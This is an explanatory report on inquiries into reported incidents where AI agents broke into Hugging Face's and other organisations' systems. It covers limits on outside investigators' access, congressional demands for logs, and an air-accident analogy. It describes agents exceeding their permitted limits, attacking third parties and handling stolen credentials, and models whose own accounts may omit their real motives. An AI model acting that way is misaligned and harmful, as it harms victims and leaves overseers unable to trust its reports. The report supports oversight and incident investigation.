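The publishers got those chats because a court ordered it. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the outside team from METR and Redwood Research could read only what OpenAI agreed to show them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had urged companies in July to keep a systematic log of incidents in which agents act against their developers' intentions, and to investigate the worst in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them closely. METR had recently documented 44 such incidents with the help of four leading developers.

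The table compares its requests with the conditions that Wijk and colleagues describe.

| What METR wanted for a full investigation | What the outside team had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments to reconstruct them | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
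| Searches of the training data for earlier cases | Outside the agreed questions |
| Weeks or months | Six days |

The outside team could not use the internal research model responsible for about 95% of the agents. After the incident OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. That was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just led an attack, but it meant the outside team could not restart the model from points in the original transcripts. This was a serious loss, because Anthropic's researchers changed their minds about several of their own incidents only after restarting the models in this way.

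Six of the seven agreed questions resembled ones METR had proposed in July, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the test itself had contributed. The agreement left out three of METR's other topics: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. Readers can therefore learn a good deal about what happened on the message board, but much less about whether it will happen again.

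Wijk and colleagues also lacked some of the evidence. When OpenAI rebuilt the server in early July, it did not carry over the agents' old messages. OpenAI says it had saved the old contents, but the team saw no board activity between 26 June and 6 July. They received one transcript from before the change, and OpenAI attested that they were missing no critical steps. The transcripts had no timestamps for the agents' individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them in the time available, so the team estimated them.

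Critics were harsher about the terms than the team was. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, asked why the team had only six days, why OpenAI had limited the dates, and why it had not preserved about 10% of the logs. The last question goes a little too far, because the 10% is the team's estimate of what its own collection lacked. Some of those logs were missing because of resets of the agents' own workspaces, and Wijk and colleagues give no figure for how much OpenAI could have kept.

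Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's report omitted the exact prompt the company gave the agents. It also omitted code and the agents' real messages, some of which OpenAI staff had already shown at a security conference. Hugging Face, the victim, had published a slightly shorter report that included specific lines of code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI did not respond when Forlini asked about the prompt. The outside team described the instructions in general terms, saying that agents were told to use only the intended weakness and that any other method would fail.

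Other commentators doubted that the inquiry was independent, because OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report and decide whether to invite the investigators back. Wijk and colleagues had acknowledged part of this. But OpenAI did invite the team back twice to look at more data, whereas a company determined to hide what happened could have ended the inquiry after the first two days.

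### Congress asks for the logs

Rep. Greg Casar's office (2026) published a 10 August letter in which Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, and 21 other members of Congress asked Anthropic to publicly release the logs of its three break-ins. They also asked for the task instructions, the scoring incentives, the models' written reasoning or a detailed account of it, and what records Irregular, the company that built the tests, had kept. The last request was sensible because a run on a contractor's computers can leave evidence in two companies' files, and perhaps neither company sees all of it.

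One question in the letter was how Anthropic could conclude from transcripts alone that its models had believed they were in a simulation, when its own research had found that models often leave out what drives their behaviour. Anthropic later changed its mind about Claude's explanations.

Anthropic replied to the letter on 24 August without releasing the logs. Casar (2026) wrote back, complaining that the company had also not said how often in the past year its internally used models had acted outside their permitted limits. He asked again whether anyone had collected network logs from the tests, and whose job it was to review them. Network logs would have been a useful second record because they did not depend on the model's account of events.

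Anthropic had written that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the behaviour in all three incidents. Casar's best argument was his reply that nobody outside the company could evaluate this claim without the logs. The logs alone would not settle it completely, since someone would also have to run the safeguards on them, but an outsider with both could test the claim in an afternoon or a week.

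Twenty-eight members of Congress sent OpenAI a similar letter, according to *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident* (2026), a press release from Casar's office. OpenAI did not release its logs either. *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), another press release, quotes Casar's complaint about the "limited scope" of the investigation into the Hugging Face attack. He gave both companies until 15 September to answer in full.

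A letter from individual members of Congress has no legal force, since only committees can issue subpoenas. midian182, in *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*, reports that two senators also sent requests. Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry through a Senate subcommittee and sent OpenAI 16 questions, due by 1 October. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked for answers by 24 September, and asked whether OpenAI had restricted what METR and Redwood could see.

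### The reasons for withholding them

OpenAI said it limited the quotations it published from its agents' reasoning to protect its intellectual property. It gave the same reason for removing some figures, such as the size of agents' budgets, and details of how it had trained the internal model. The concern is real, because a rival could train its own models on a large collection of raw reasoning. OpenAI had already cited competitive advantage in 2024 when it decided not to show ChatGPT users its models' full reasoning.

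Security is a stronger argument against publishing whole transcripts online. The July transcripts describe step by step how agents broke into a company's systems, and some contain stolen credentials. They also involve organisations that may not want the publicity. Anthropic did not name the three organisations its models had attacked, and Wijk and colleagues left out some search terms because the terms referred to outside services not yet publicly linked to the incident.

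Neither reason explains why an investigator sworn to secrecy should not read everything. OpenAI says it gave the outside team its transcripts without redactions, and the team noticed no sign of any. The company could therefore show the records to outsiders without publishing them. The critics objected to OpenAI's control over the inquiry.

Companies might answer that they had no obligation to invite anyone, and that treating the first company to do so harshly will discourage the rest. Wijk and colleagues shared the second concern. But the argument applies only while access is voluntary. If a law required access, a company could not avoid scrutiny by being less helpful than its competitors.

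### What air-accident investigators can do

Kahn reports that Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited the scope of a crash investigation in this way. Kahn concludes that AI needs a regulator that can compel companies to hand over evidence.

In the United States, such crashes are investigated by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency separate from the one that regulates aviation. It can demand records and testimony by subpoena. Manufacturers such as Boeing can join an investigation as a "party" because their engineers know the aircraft best, and airlines can join too, but the NTSB decides who takes part, leads the work and writes the final report. Parties may not release information about the investigation without its permission. In 2024 the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to information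 about one case after a Boeing executive discussed it with reporters.

Federal law also forbids the agency to publish the audio from a cockpit voice recorder, to keep pilots' last words from being broadcast. Investigators listen to the recording and publish a written transcript of the relevant parts. Under a similar arrangement for AI incidents, investigators could read every transcript and publish the passages that support their findings, with working exploits removed. This would resolve most of the companies' objections to releasing logs.

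This system is easier to run for air travel because everyone notices when an airliner crashes, whereas Anthropic's victims did not know that anything had happened. An AI investigator would therefore also need companies to find and report incidents. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in the summer of 2026, would require reports of critical safety incidents and create an undersecretary of commerce for AI security, according to CFO Dive.

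Regulators also require aircraft to carry recorders and set how much they must hold, but the requirement can be too weak. In January 2024 a panel blew off the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The cockpit voice recorder held only two hours of sound, and nobody switched it off in time, so it recorded over the accident. The NTSB then asked Boeing for its records of the work on that panel, but the company could not find any. Boeing had also overwritten the security video from the factory. The NTSB had the power to demand these records but could not recover them. Later that year Congress required airliners to carry voice recorders that hold 25 hours.
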